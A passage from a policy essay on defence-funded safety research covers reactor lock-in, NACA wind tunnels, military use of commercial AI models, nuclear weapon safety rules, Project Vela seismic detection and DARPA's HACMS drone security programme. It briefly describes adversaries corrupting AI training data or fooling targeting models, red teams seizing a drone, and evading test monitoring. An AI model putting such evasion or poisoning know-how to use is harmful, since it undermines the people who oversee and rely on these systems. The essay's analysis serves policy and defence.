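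Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the first light-water plant costs 100, the first gas-cooled plant would cost 90, and each doubling of the number built cuts the cost of either design by 10%. After eight light-water plants, the latest costs about 73. A utility choosing its next plant compares 73 with 90 and picks light water, although the eighth gas-cooled plant would have cost only about 66. No single utility has a reason to pay for the first seven gas-cooled plants.

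The Navy's programme provided the first experience with light-water reactors. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse added to that experience by selling about a dozen plants at fixed prices, at a heavy loss, and the American government helped to finance light-water plants in Europe.

The choice mattered for safety because radioactive decay in a reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, starting at about 7% of full power. That is about 5 megawatts for a reactor producing 70 megawatts of heat, roughly the size of an early submarine's, and about 210 for a power station producing 3,000. If the water stops removing that heat, the fuel melts, as it did at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. Civilian plants therefore needed elaborate emergency cooling, backup power and strong containment buildings.

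Some gas-cooled reactors use ceramic-coated fuel that tolerates very high temperatures, and small ones can shed their leftover heat without pumps. In 2023, operators of a Chinese plant of this type tested each of its two reactors by cutting power to the cooling systems, and both cooled down without intervention. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* makes the strong claim that dependence on light-water reactors kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents.

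That claim is hard to prove, since nobody knows how a world full of gas-cooled plants would have fared. The worst accident, at Chernobyl, involved a Soviet design that combined water cooling with a graphite moderator, and the containment at Three Mile Island kept in almost all of the radioactive material. But lock-in affects safety evidence as well as construction costs. Regulations, test rigs and computer models were developed around light water reactors, so the developer of another design had to pay for much of its evidence from scratch. The Navy did not have to consider that cost when it chose a reactor for submarines.

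### Wind tunnels open to rivals

Congress created the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the forerunner of NASA, in 1915. Its laboratories served the Army, the Navy and aircraft manufacturers at a time when few companies could have afforded equipment of the same quality.

Small models were a poor guide to full-size wings until NACA's variable-density tunnel opened at Langley, Virginia, in 1922. How air flows around a shape depends largely on a quantity called the Reynolds number:

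Re = ρVL / μ

where ρ is the density of the air, V its speed, L the size of the object and μ the air's viscosity, or resistance to flowing. A model one twentieth of full size has a Reynolds number one twentieth as large at the same speed, so its results can mislead. NACA engineers compressed the air to about 20 times normal pressure. This raised ρ twentyfold and barely changed μ, so the small model behaved much more like the real wing.

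In 1933 NACA published this tunnel's measurements of 78 related wing sections. Designers could compare the lift and drag of each shape and choose one, and both the DC-3 airliner and the B-17 bomber used shapes from NACA's catalogues. Any rival could use the published measurements, so this was the kind of research that Arrow expected firms to neglect.

Some of the facilities dealt directly with safety. In Langley's spin tunnel, engineers launched scale models into a rising column of air to see whether a pilot could recover from a spin. A tunnel in Cleveland reproduced the ice that forms on wings and propellers in clouds. Military aircraft took up much of the facilities' time, especially during the Second World War, when NACA also kept many results secret. But ice endangers airliners and bombers in the same way, so research done for military aircraft also helped civilian ones.

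The Unitary Wind Tunnel Plan Act of 1949 made a set of new NACA tunnels available primarily to industry for testing models of aircraft and missiles. It required NACA to allocate tunnel time in the public interest, emphasising the needs of the armed services while giving due consideration to civilian ones. Civilian projects could therefore use equipment that defence budgets justified, though they might have to wait for military work.

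A national test range for AI could work on similar terms, and the cost per user would fall in the same way. It would be harder to maintain, because the wing data of 1933 are still correct, while benchmarks for AI models soon need replacing.

### Commercial AI models in military use

Chip technology eventually began to pass from civilian to military use. The government's share of all American semiconductor purchases fell from a peak of 48% in 1960 to 6% in 1973. According to Slomovic, companies lost interest in military orders because the military wanted extensive reliability paperwork, chips that survived unusual heat and radiation, and supplies of the same part for the whole life of a weapon. To catch up, the Pentagon started a programme for very fast chips in 1979. Its cost grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion, and the services were slow to put the results into weapons.

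In 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry told the services to use commercial specifications where they could and military ones only as a last resort. A law passed that year directed agencies to prefer commercial products. These changes gave the military access to a much larger and faster-moving industry, but removed some of the testing requirements introduced with the Minuteman missile. When important American satellites began to fail in the early 2000s, reviewers cited the loss of some military standards, though other changes in the industry also contributed.

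AI has followed the same policy much faster. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In his AI strategy memo of January 2026, Hegseth called for deploying new models within 30 days of public release and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment.

The Pentagon has a good case for buying commercial AI models. Private investors and civilian customers have already paid for them, and the military could not easily reproduce them with its own research budget. Large numbers of users find faults that a small group of testers would miss. A model built only for the military would probably lag behind, and officers who had to use it might turn to commercial ones without permission. For drafting memos or searching regulations, a commercial model has had more relevant testing than the Pentagon could commission.

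Critics object to using commercial AI models for intelligence and targeting. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that debate about AI and weapons had concentrated on whether models might help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon. They wrote that militaries were already adopting commercial models for surveillance and target selection, uses for which nobody had adequately assessed them. They also worried that the models contain personal data from their training, and that an adversary could corrupt training material taken from the public internet. They proposed keeping military systems separate from commercial models.

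A civilian test score can be accurate and still mislead a military user. Suppose a model correctly flags 95% of armoured vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of all others. In a test on 10,000 images, half of which show armour, it raises 4,750 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are wrong. The military then uses the same model over a road where one vehicle in a hundred is armoured. Among 10,000 vehicles, it raises 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so about two thirds of its alarms are wrong. In practice, an enemy would also be trying to fool the model.

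Separating military AI entirely from commercial models, as the critics propose, would give up most of the advantages of buying. A less drastic remedy is to require separate evidence for each new use, as Apollo's engineers did with a commercially available chip. Thirty days leaves little time for that, since the baking and operating tests alone took two weeks for Apollo's gates, which had only one function. The military would also have to pay for such trials, since few other customers need them.

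### What economists have measured

Economists have estimated how much defence research affects the rest of the economy. They measure spending, patents, jobs and sales, not accidents or the quality of testing, so their results are only indirect evidence about safety.

Comparing industries that receive a lot of government research money with those that receive little can mislead, because governments may favour industries that are already growing or rescue ones in trouble. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, addressed this problem by using changes in national defence budgets. Wars and political tensions change a country's total defence research for reasons that have little to do with the prospects of, say, its chemical industry. The economists predicted how much each industry would gain or lose from those national changes, then examined what happened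 to its privately funded research afterwards. Their data covered industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and individual French firms.

On average, a 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research in the same industry or firm. Private research in the same industry in other countries also rose, and the extra private research raised productivity. The estimates depend on the assumption that industries with a lot of defence research would otherwise have followed the same trends as other industries, which nobody can check directly.

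The result is a ratio of percentages, so the dollar amounts depend on how much public and private research an industry already has. In an industry with $1 billion of public research and $3 billion of private research, a 10% public increase would cost $100 million and bring in at least $150 million of private money. If the two amounts were reversed, a 10% public increase would cost $300 million and bring in about $50 million to $60 million. Research on military-only AI resembles the reversed case because it has very little private spending to build on, so the average from civilian industries is a poor guide to how much company money a new Pentagon testing programme would attract.

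During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development paid universities and companies to work on radar, medicines and much else. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) traced the resulting inventions and compared places and technologies that had received more of the money with those that had received less. Places that received more developed clusters of invention and gained high-technology businesses and jobs, and the effect lasted at least into the 1970s. The contracts also shifted American invention as a whole towards the fields the agency had funded.

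War is an unusual setting, however, and the agency had urgent problems, users who would adopt a solution at once, and scientists willing to drop other work. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat warn against applying the model's lessons too freely elsewhere. Peacetime AI testing has none of those advantages to the same degree, though it does have a clear user.

How the government asks for research also matters. The US Air Force awards research money to small businesses through competitions. In a conventional competition, officials describe the product they want, and in an open one, firms propose their own ideas. Because the Air Force ran both kinds at the same time, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025) could compare them in *Opening Up Military Innovation*. They used evaluators' scores to compare firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost, since the two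 groups should have been similar beforehand.

Open awards increased both commercial innovation and the military's adoption of the firms' technology. Conventional awards had no positive effect on new technology, but they led winners to win more awards from the same programme, which Howell and colleagues call lock-in. Open competitions attract different firms, including less established ones, but the economists found that openness also helped independently of this difference in applicants.

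Pentagon officials seeking safety research from firms would have to name the problem, though they could leave the method open. An open competition works partly because firms know of commercial uses that officials haven't thought of. But a firm with a free choice has little reason to propose a test for camouflaged armour, which has one customer.

### Wages, secrecy and the civilian alternative

In 1998 the economist Austan Goolsbee pointed out that new government money for research may mostly raise the pay of scientists and engineers instead of producing more research, because their supply changes slowly. Using American wage data from 1968 to 1994, he found that government research spending, especially on defence, did raise scientists' incomes. He concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves could be 30% to 50% too high. Companies that receive no government money also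 have to pay their staff more, and may do less research as a result.

Moretti and colleagues found that companies hired more research staff as well as spending more, so higher pay cannot explain the whole increase in spending. Over a decade, higher pay should also draw more people into the field. The objection about pay is stronger over two or three years, the usual horizon in AI. Few people can both evaluate a frontier model and work with classified data, and a sudden large programme might mainly hire them away from other safety work. Steady funding that also pays for training would do better.

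Secrecy limits the spread of technology between military and civilian use. Bell Labs, which invented the transistor in 1947, feared that the military would classify it and told officials only a week before the public announcement. It could wait that long because it had used no government money. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices later stayed out of the Pentagon's fast-chip programme partly because of its security rules, according to Slomovic. Gross studied more than 11,000 patent applications that the US government ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War. The orders kept sensitive technology hidden, but they also slowed later inventions that would have built on it.

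The engineers who tested Apollo's logic gates could publish their test methods without revealing how the spacecraft used the gates, and they could report that suppliers differed without naming them. A military AI tester could similarly publish a method for finding the errors a system makes in bad weather while keeping the sensor data and scores classified. This would be harder when the method itself reveals a weakness, as a technique for fooling a particular radar would.

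The last objection is that governments could get more civilian benefit by paying for civilian research directly. None of these studies settles the matter. Moretti and colleagues used defence budgets to estimate how government research affects private research, but they did not compare a defence programme with an equally large civilian one. Slomovic cites a 1977 MIT study which found that almost none of the major semiconductor innovations came directly from defence-sponsored projects.

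The purchase of chips for Minuteman missiles can be defended because the government was buying the missiles anyway and got a chip industry as well. But civilian benefits would be a weak reason to start a defence programme. A government that wants safer airliners or power stations can pay for them directly, and might then avoid inheriting a design chosen for a submarine. A civilian agency has much less reason to pay for trials of a targeting model under radar jamming, so the direct benefit to the armed forces, and to the people near their targets, has to justify the cost of that work.

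## Direct state funding: nuclear weapon safety and test detection

During the Cold War, the US government fully funded two kinds of research that had no commercial buyer. Weapon engineers tried to stop American nuclear bombs from exploding by accident or without authorization, and seismologists tried to detect other countries' underground nuclear tests. Both groups had funding for decades, but bombs without the best safety features stayed in service long after engineers had invented those features, while the detection network was running within a few years. Much of the difference came from who inside the government wanted the results.

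### The rules for a bomb in an accident

The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency whose weapons work later passed to the Energy Department, owned three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos and Livermore designed the nuclear explosives, and Sandia engineered most of the other parts, including the electrical system that arms and fires a weapon. Congress kept inflation-adjusted funding and staffing for weapons research fairly constant for several decades after 1958, according to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001). William Stevens, who ran Sandia's nuclear safety department, wrote the history partly from memory. He recalls that engineers expected to spend their careers on weapons, so a bomb's designers were often still there when a flaw turned up.

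In most nuclear weapons, a shell of high explosive surrounds a plutonium core called the pit. If the whole shell detonates evenly, it squeezes the pit and starts a chain reaction. A bullet or a crash would probably set off the shell at one point, which squeezes the pit unevenly. A weapon is one-point safe if such a detonation has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT. The nuclear parts must be designed to meet this standard without a separate safety device.

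That wording dates from April 1968. Before then, the laboratories had found a case in which detonation at one particular point had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a nuclear yield. Under the earlier version, the weapon could still pass if an accident had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off the explosive at that point, because the two probabilities multiply to one in a million. Stevens distrusts this kind of multiplication because it tends to hide the errors in each estimate. The new wording applies the limit wherever the detonation starts.

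A month earlier Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon committee that dealt with the commission, had limited the probability that faults in a weapon's own components would detonate it prematurely. The limit was one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal storage and operation, and one in a million per crash, fire or other abnormal situation. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a report by three physicists under Sidney Drell, reprints both sets of rules.

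The older requirement limited the chance of an accidental explosion to one in a million, without saying whether that applied to each weapon. Walske worried about how it would look if people read it that way. With 10,000 weapons, the chance that at least one would explode by accident would be about 1 in 100, which no official could defend. At one in a billion per weapon, the chance for the whole stockpile falls to 1 in 100,000.

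Testing alone cannot confirm a one-in-a-million limit. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below p, testers need about 3/p trials without a failure, which here means three million simulated accidents. Sandia's engineers therefore divided the problem into parts they could test. They enclosed the critical electrical components behind a barrier and let power in only through two switches called strong links. One closes when it receives a coded signal from the operator, and the other when it detects motion that matches the weapon's flight. Older switches needed only a 28-volt current, which a damaged aircraft wire might supply.

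Tests could show that each strong link would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If the two links fail independently, the chance that both fail in an accident is below 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The engineers also added a weak link, a part the weapon needs to detonate. It fails at a lower temperature than the strong links, so a fire should disable the weapon before the strong links fail.

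The calculation assumes that the two links fail independently. If one accident in 100,000 defeated both links through a shared cause, the total probability would be about 1.1 in 100,000, or 11 times the limit. Engineers reduced this danger by making the two links respond to different signals. Two image-recognition models on the same drone would give much weaker protection if they had been trained on similar pictures, because the same camouflage could fool both.

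Permissive action links, or PALs, are coded locks that guard against unauthorised use by blocking the arming of a weapon until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered them for weapons assigned to NATO in 1962. Many officers disliked the locks, and Stevens remembers open hostility to Walske over them on a tour of bases in Europe. Officials refused to let Marvin Gustavson, a Livermore scientist, join that trip, and people openly said this was because he supported better locks. But the locks' customer was the president, who had authority over the armed forces and wanted to be sure that nobody else could use the weapons. Not every weapon had a lock, and in 1990 a missile submarine's crew could still physically launch without a code from outside.

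### What Palomares and Thule changed

In January 1966 a B-52 bomber collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares in Spain, killing seven of the eleven crew. The bomber carried four nuclear bombs, and the high explosive in two of them detonated when they hit the ground. The blasts scattered plutonium but produced no nuclear yield. American crews shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation to the United States, and recovered the last bomb from the sea in April.

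Two years later another B-52 crashed and burned on sea ice near Thule in Greenland. This time the explosive in all four bombs detonated, and the clean-up took four months.

The quickest safety gain came from ending bomber flights with nuclear weapons, which required no research. The Air Force had been keeping armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. It reduced these flights after Palomares and stopped them after Thule, partly because of cost and the growing number of missiles that could reach urgent targets faster. When the Drell panel reported in 1990, no American nuclear weapon had scattered plutonium in an accident since the flights ended.

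The accidents also led the laboratories to devote more of their safety effort to scattered plutonium. A committee under the physicist Edward Teller met within three months of Palomares and urged the Air Force to consider putting a mechanical device in every bomb to block a nuclear yield. Such a device would not have helped the Spanish farmers, whose land was contaminated when the bombs' ordinary explosive scattered plutonium. Discussion of the numerical limits had begun in 1967, so Thule did not cause them, though Walske issued his letter less than two months after the crash.

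Sandia's managers needed prompting to expand safety work. In an internal memo titled "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety", Tom Brumleve, an engineer at its Livermore site, wrote that many people assessed whether weapons would work but few assessed whether they were safe. Managers recalled the copies and kept one on file. Stevens thought the memo ignored Sandia's achievements and would have helped the laboratory's critics, though he credits it with starting a debate. In July 1968 Sandia set up a full safety department under Stevens.

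Engineers on one project of that period, Crescent, designed a bomb to survive almost any accident. They put the critical parts inside a hard, insulated case, but this made the bomb several inches wider and much heavier, and Stevens judged that the Air Force would probably not want it. The project's more successful electrical work produced a new switch that responded only to a particular train of pulses, an early step towards the strong links.

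### Why known fixes waited

Sandia had developed the strong-link system by 1972, and the Air Force received the first bomb that used it in 1977. The Drell panel called the system relatively simple and inexpensive. Weapons with a second improvement, insensitive high explosive, entered the stockpile in 1979. This explosive needs an impact of about 1,200 miles per hour to detonate, while ordinary high explosive can detonate at about 100.

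Most older weapons got neither the strong-link system nor insensitive explosive. A presidential task group found in 1985 that the government had known how to make the stockpile safer since 1973, and called it "distressing" that modifications had not begun until 1984. In 1990, about 52% of American nuclear weapons had the strong-link system and only 25% had insensitive explosive.

Safety upgrades came out of a limited stockpile improvement budget, and officials gave priority to producing new weapons. Modifying older bombs also seemed wasteful because officials expected new models to replace them, but many of the older bombs stayed in service for years.

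Some safety fixes also reduced military performance. Insensitive explosive has about two thirds of the energy of the ordinary kind by weight, so a warhead needs more of it. In 1983 the government had to choose the explosive for the W88 warhead on the Navy's Trident II missile. According to the Drell panel, the insensitive kind would have meant a modest cut in each warhead's yield, a cut of perhaps 10% in range, or seven warheads on a fully loaded missile instead of eight. Officials chose the ordinary explosive because they valued maximum range and thought that the remoteness of submarine bases made the safety gain insignificant.

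The missile's upper stage made that choice riskier. The warheads sit around the third-stage motor, whose propellant can detonate, so a loading accident might set off the motor and then the explosive in the warheads. A safer propellant would have shortened the missile's range by less than 4%. Planners could calculate that loss exactly, but nobody could calculate the accident risk with any confidence, so the comparison favoured range.

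The SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried while waiting on runways, was an even clearer case. Sandia and others had raised concerns in secret since 1974 about a fire on board or a crash nearby. In May 1990 Energy Department officials assured senators that all the weapons were now safe, but the directors of the three laboratories cast doubt on this at the same hearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990). The defence secretary took the missile off alert bombers the next month, within weeks of the concerns becoming public.

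### What the Drell panel found

That December, Drell, former Livermore director John Foster and Nobel laureate Charles Townes reported that new three-dimensional computer models had shown the older two-dimensional ones to be inadequate and sometimes misleading. They also reported that for some warheads, the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than the laboratories had believed. There was still no numerical limit for scattering plutonium, although the explosive in one warhead could contaminate about 100 square kilometres, which would cost at least half a billion dollars to clean up.

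The panel put much of the blame on the way officials reviewed safety. The armed service that would use a weapon always chaired the two main review groups, and most members usually reported to it. The Energy Department's top weapons post, which was supposed to balance the military's interests, had gone without a permanent holder for more than three years.

Among other changes, the physicists wanted independent "red teams" to look for flaws in each weapon. Red team members could not belong to the team developing that weapon, and a red team could take an unresolved dispute to the secretaries of the two departments. The physicists also wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that a lack of evidence of danger would no longer count as evidence of safety. They did not think these changes required a larger total budget, but they asked for steady funding and for experiments to fill gaps in the accident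 data.

*Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a 1995 paper by the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group, argues that the upgrades were poor value because other federal safety spending did far more good per dollar. The group believed that retirements had resolved most of the panel's concerns and that changing how the military handled weapons was the simplest way to reduce the remaining risk. The end of the bomber flights supports that last point. Rowan's *A Perfect Record* notes that no nuclear warhead has ever detonated by accident.

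The per-dollar comparison is less convincing because it depends on the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion, which nobody can measure. The strong links were also cheap, so the argument works better against the expensive new research facilities the group was campaigning against than against installing a proven switch.

### Project Vela

Until the late 1950s the nuclear powers tested mostly in the atmosphere, where other countries could pick up sound waves and radioactive debris. In September 1957 the United States fully contained a 1.7-kiloton explosion under the Nevada desert. Other countries could detect a test like that from a distance only by its seismic waves. American, British and Soviet experts met in Geneva the next summer and recommended a network of 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land. They expected it to detect and identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or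 more.

Further American tests that October cast doubt on this estimate. A panel led by the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended spending about $18 million a year on better instruments and basic research. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, American seismology had been receiving about $0.7 million a year in national support, and the government raised its spending to the proposed level.

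The Pentagon started the programme, soon known as Project Vela, in September 1959 through its Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA. Funding for the part that dealt with detecting underground tests grew from $10 million in the first year to a rate of about $66 million in the second. In *Vela Uniform*, Bates (1961) called this part the largest effort in the country devoted to studying the Earth. This part invited proposals from universities and companies, including foreign ones. DARPA's *Vela* describes other parts of the project, which put sensors on satellites to detect explosions in the air and in space.

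Vela spent $202 million on seismology before 1970, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). This equals little more than three years of spending at the 1961 rate. The 1961 figure also covered a programme of underground explosions. Officials indefinitely postponed the planned nuclear explosions after the Soviet Union objected that they could help weapon designers.

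A good part of the money went into a standard set of instruments for seismic stations around the world. The network soon had about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States. Every station recorded continuously in the same format, so scientists could compare records of the same earthquake from different countries. These records helped establish the theory of plate tectonics in the 1960s because they were accurate enough to show where the plates meet and how they move. USGS, the federal geological survey that later took over the network, called it "a remarkably successful program". The agency planned a digital successor with 128 stations in more than 80 countries.

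### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Detecting a tremor is easier than telling whether an explosion or an earthquake caused it. In 1958 the experts accepted only one method of distinguishing the two. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every distant station should be upwards. An earthquake is a slip along a fault, which pushes some areas and pulls others, so at least some stations should record a downward movement first. The method fails when background noise hides the first movement, as it often does with small events.

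Any unidentified seismic event might be a secret test, and the United States proposed sending inspectors to investigate, so the number of suspicious earthquakes became a central issue in the treaty talks. In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the real figure was about zero.

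Part of the error came from the formula that converts an explosion's yield into seismic magnitude, m = a + b log Y, where Y is the yield in kilotons and a and b depend on the rock. Richards and Zavales give three versions of the formula.

| Test site and date of formula | Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, as Romney apparently used it in 1959 | m = 3.9 + 0.67 log Y | 19 kilotons |
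| Nevada, published in 1981 | m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | about 10 kilotons |
| Main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, published in 1992 | m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | 2.5 kilotons |

A five-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would have registered at about magnitude 5.0, not the 4.4 given by the early formula. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so this mistake alone would make the estimated number of suspicious events about four times too high. Romney also overestimated how many earthquakes occur each year and underestimated how well a network could detect them.

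Vela's researchers corrected much of this within a few years. Better records lowered the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. Instruments in deep boreholes improved the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of five to ten. Seismologists also learned to tell explosions from earthquakes by comparing two kinds of waves, because an explosion produces much weaker surface waves than an earthquake with equally strong deep waves.

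American scientists also worked out how to evade their own monitoring system. Albert Latter of RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, calculated that setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity might make its signal up to 300 times weaker. Berkner's panel expected the reduction to be nearer tenfold. Soviet negotiators asked why a country that wanted a treaty would study how to cheat on it. But the study was useful, because it is hard to trust a monitoring method that nobody has tried to evade. Preparing a cavity for a trial also proved slow and expensive, which suggested that a country trying to cheat would have trouble too.

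### Who judged the results

The Pentagon and the weapons laboratories together set the goal for weapon safety, and the service that wanted the weapon dominated the committees that judged whether the goal had been met. The evidence was secret, so few outsiders could object. The Drell panel published its general findings but had to classify its chapter on individual weapons. Secrecy also meant that few people outside the laboratories knew the subject well enough to review it, so the panel asked Congress to relax conflict-of-interest rules to let laboratory staff serve in government and return to their old jobs.

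The government partly made up for the lack of outside criticism by having Los Alamos and Livermore compete on designs and review each other's work. Independent review inside the system sometimes worked. In 1967 Sandia's representative, Bob Reed, objected to a Livermore plan for handling a nuclear device in a natural-gas experiment, and the organisers postponed the test to change the plan. Livermore's test director tried and failed to have Reed removed from later reviews.

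Negotiators set the goal for detection research. In 1960, for instance, the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which gave seismologists a threshold to work towards. Seismologists could then try their methods on earthquakes and foreign tests. About 1,500 underground nuclear tests took place in the three decades after 1963, while weapon engineers had only a few dozen serious accidents to learn from. University scientists could also check official claims against their own records. When the Atomic Energy Commission announced that stations had detected the 1957 Nevada explosion no farther than 250 miles (400 kilometres) away, scientists protested, and the commission had to revise the distance to 3,700 kilometres.

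Politics affected the research even though it was open. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth found that in the late 1950s American and Soviet scientists disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and the handling of data. The commission also had a stake in whether tests could be detected, because it ran the tests that a treaty would stop. Decades later, in Columbia University's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*, a Columbia seismologist described resistance to the idea that seismology could detect tests, particularly inside DARPA, which paid for the research.

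Seismologists can estimate the smallest explosion a network will detect, but whether missing a smaller one matters is not a scientific question. In 1962 an American panel concluded that tests below the network's threshold would still let the Soviet Union study most of the important principles of weapon design. Anyone who accepted this could oppose a ban no matter how well the instruments worked.

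### The treaty as a customer

The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, but not underground. Doubts about detection were one reason. The United States wanted eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union would accept only two or three. A complete ban also lacked support in the Senate, so better seismology might not have been enough to secure one. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963, a few years too late for the negotiations. The research had begun only once those negotiations were under way. Governments that may one day want to verify limits on AI systems therefore have a reason to fund verification research before negotiations begin.

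The partial treaty helped keep the research going. One of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's four conditions for supporting ratification was better monitoring. The Air Force also wanted to know what the Soviet Union was testing, regardless of the treaty. Later agreements needed more precise measurements. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, so seismologists had to estimate yield as well as detect explosions. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the two governments renegotiated the treaty's verification rules between 1982 and 1990.

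The network of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has 170 planned seismic stations, the same number as one version of the Geneva plan. Only 50 send data continuously, but Richards and Zavales expected those 50 to outperform what the experts had predicted for a network of 170. The network operates even though the treaty has not entered into force. Verification also remains contested. A February seminar at Princeton University (2026) discussed policymakers who reject conclusions that technical experts strongly hold.

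Nuclear safety engineers had no comparable customer outside the armed services. Their rules were not commitments to other countries, so no foreign government could complain if the United States left a bomb unmodified. The closest parallel came in the 1990s, when the United States paid to secure former Soviet weapons because it feared losing track of them.

Even with a treaty, funding for detection research was uneven. The agency's annual budget for seismic research fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, before adjusting for inflation, then rose to $18 million by 1982. Universities received around $6 million a year until 1983, but later more of the money went to computer systems and regional stations. Congress created a separate university programme in 1990, but it had budget trouble every year, and many leading seismologists chose not to apply.

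Support for outside research was about $12 million a year in 1995 and 1996. It fell to $8.8 million in fiscal 1997, which began just after President Clinton signed the test ban, and the money had to cover more kinds of monitoring. That year the Energy Department had $69.6 million for test-ban research at its own laboratories, nearly two thirds of it for satellites.

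## Research agency programmes for trustworthy military AI

DARPA, which paid for Project Vela's seismology, also funds research on whether commanders can trust their software. Vela ran for more than a decade, but most DARPA programmes now last only a few years, and no one is required to use their results. IARPA, which commissions research for the US intelligence agencies, works in much the same way.

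### How an agency programme works

A programme usually starts with one manager. DARPA and IARPA hire scientists and engineers from universities, companies and other parts of government as programme managers for terms of about three to five years, and expect them to propose problems worth solving. The manager publishes a call for proposals and picks a few teams. Granted AI, a company that advises grant applicants, describes the traditional DARPA programme as running under a single manager throughout, but a manager's term may end before the programme does.

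The manager divides the work into phases and can drop a team that misses its targets. Suppose a project costs $18 million in three equal phases, and the team has a 60% chance of passing each of the reviews that follow the first two. The agency is certain to pay for the first phase, has a 60% chance of paying for the second and a 36% chance of paying for the third, so it spends about $11.8 million on average. It can therefore fund riskier ideas than a sponsor that has to commit all the money at the start.

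A separate team, often from a government laboratory or another contractor, tests what the researchers deliver. This keeps researchers from choosing easy tests for their own work, a safeguard that nuclear weapon safety reviews often lacked.

DARPA's funding for a programme stops on its end date. The agency does not equip the armed services or maintain what they use, so another organisation has to adopt the results.

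### HACMS and software with proofs

In 2011 two computer scientists, Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage, showed that they could replace all the software in a car without touching the car. One of their four methods was a doctored song that played normally on a computer but took over the car's CD player. Military vehicles run on similar small computers, and in 2012 DARPA started High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme to make their software much harder to attack.

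Its researchers used formal methods, in which engineers write down exactly what a program must and must not do, then construct a mathematical proof that the code complies, and a computer checks each step. The idea was decades old, but only recently had the tools improved enough that they could handle programs large enough to be useful.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes three 18-month phases. All three authors managed the programme at some point, according to *HACMS Receives Prestigious DARPA “Game Changer” Award* by Galois, one of the contractors, so they are reporting on their own work.

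The aircraft team worked on two machines. The first was a hobbyist quadcopter with open software, which everyone in the programme could study. The second was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots, which only researchers with ties to Boeing could access. The team developed its techniques on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter.

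DARPA also hired professional hackers as a "red team" and gave them six weeks with each vehicle and all its documents and source code. Before the researchers had changed anything, the hackers connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the aircraft themselves.

The researchers returned the quadcopter 16 months into the programme with about 80,000 lines of new code. They had proved three things about it:

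- Attacks that exploit errors in how a program handles its memory would not work.
- The quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or came from someone without the right credentials.
- Any valid message that reached the quadcopter would eventually reach the motor controller.

The red team had another six weeks and failed to break in. The new version was not yet a full replacement, because it had only about 80% of the original's ability to follow a route by satellite navigation.

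According to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025), Boeing's engineers were confident that the Little Bird helicopter was immune to cyberattacks, but a red team quickly reached its flight-control computer. After researchers rebuilt the software, the red team tried for six weeks and could not break in. DARPA then gave it control of the part of the system that ran the camera, but it could not get from there into anything else. It failed again during a flight with two test pilots aboard.

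Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests* reports that the aircraft project cost $18 million over four and a half years. In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a large hacker convention, and invited hackers to attack it. Gernot (2021), a member of the group behind the quadcopter's core software, reported that the hackers lost "comprehensively".

These results are unusually strong for security research, but they depend on the programme's assumptions that attackers had no physical access to the vehicle and that its hardware was sound. Jamming could also still stop messages from arriving. *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (McKenna, 2017) quotes an engineer from the lead contractor as saying it had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker", which is a broader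 claim than the proofs supported.

A proof also needs an exact statement of what the software should do. Engineers can write one for the messages an autopilot may accept, but nobody can define a tank precisely in terms of the pixels in a camera image. A drone built with these methods would therefore reject forged commands but could still mistake a bus for a tank.

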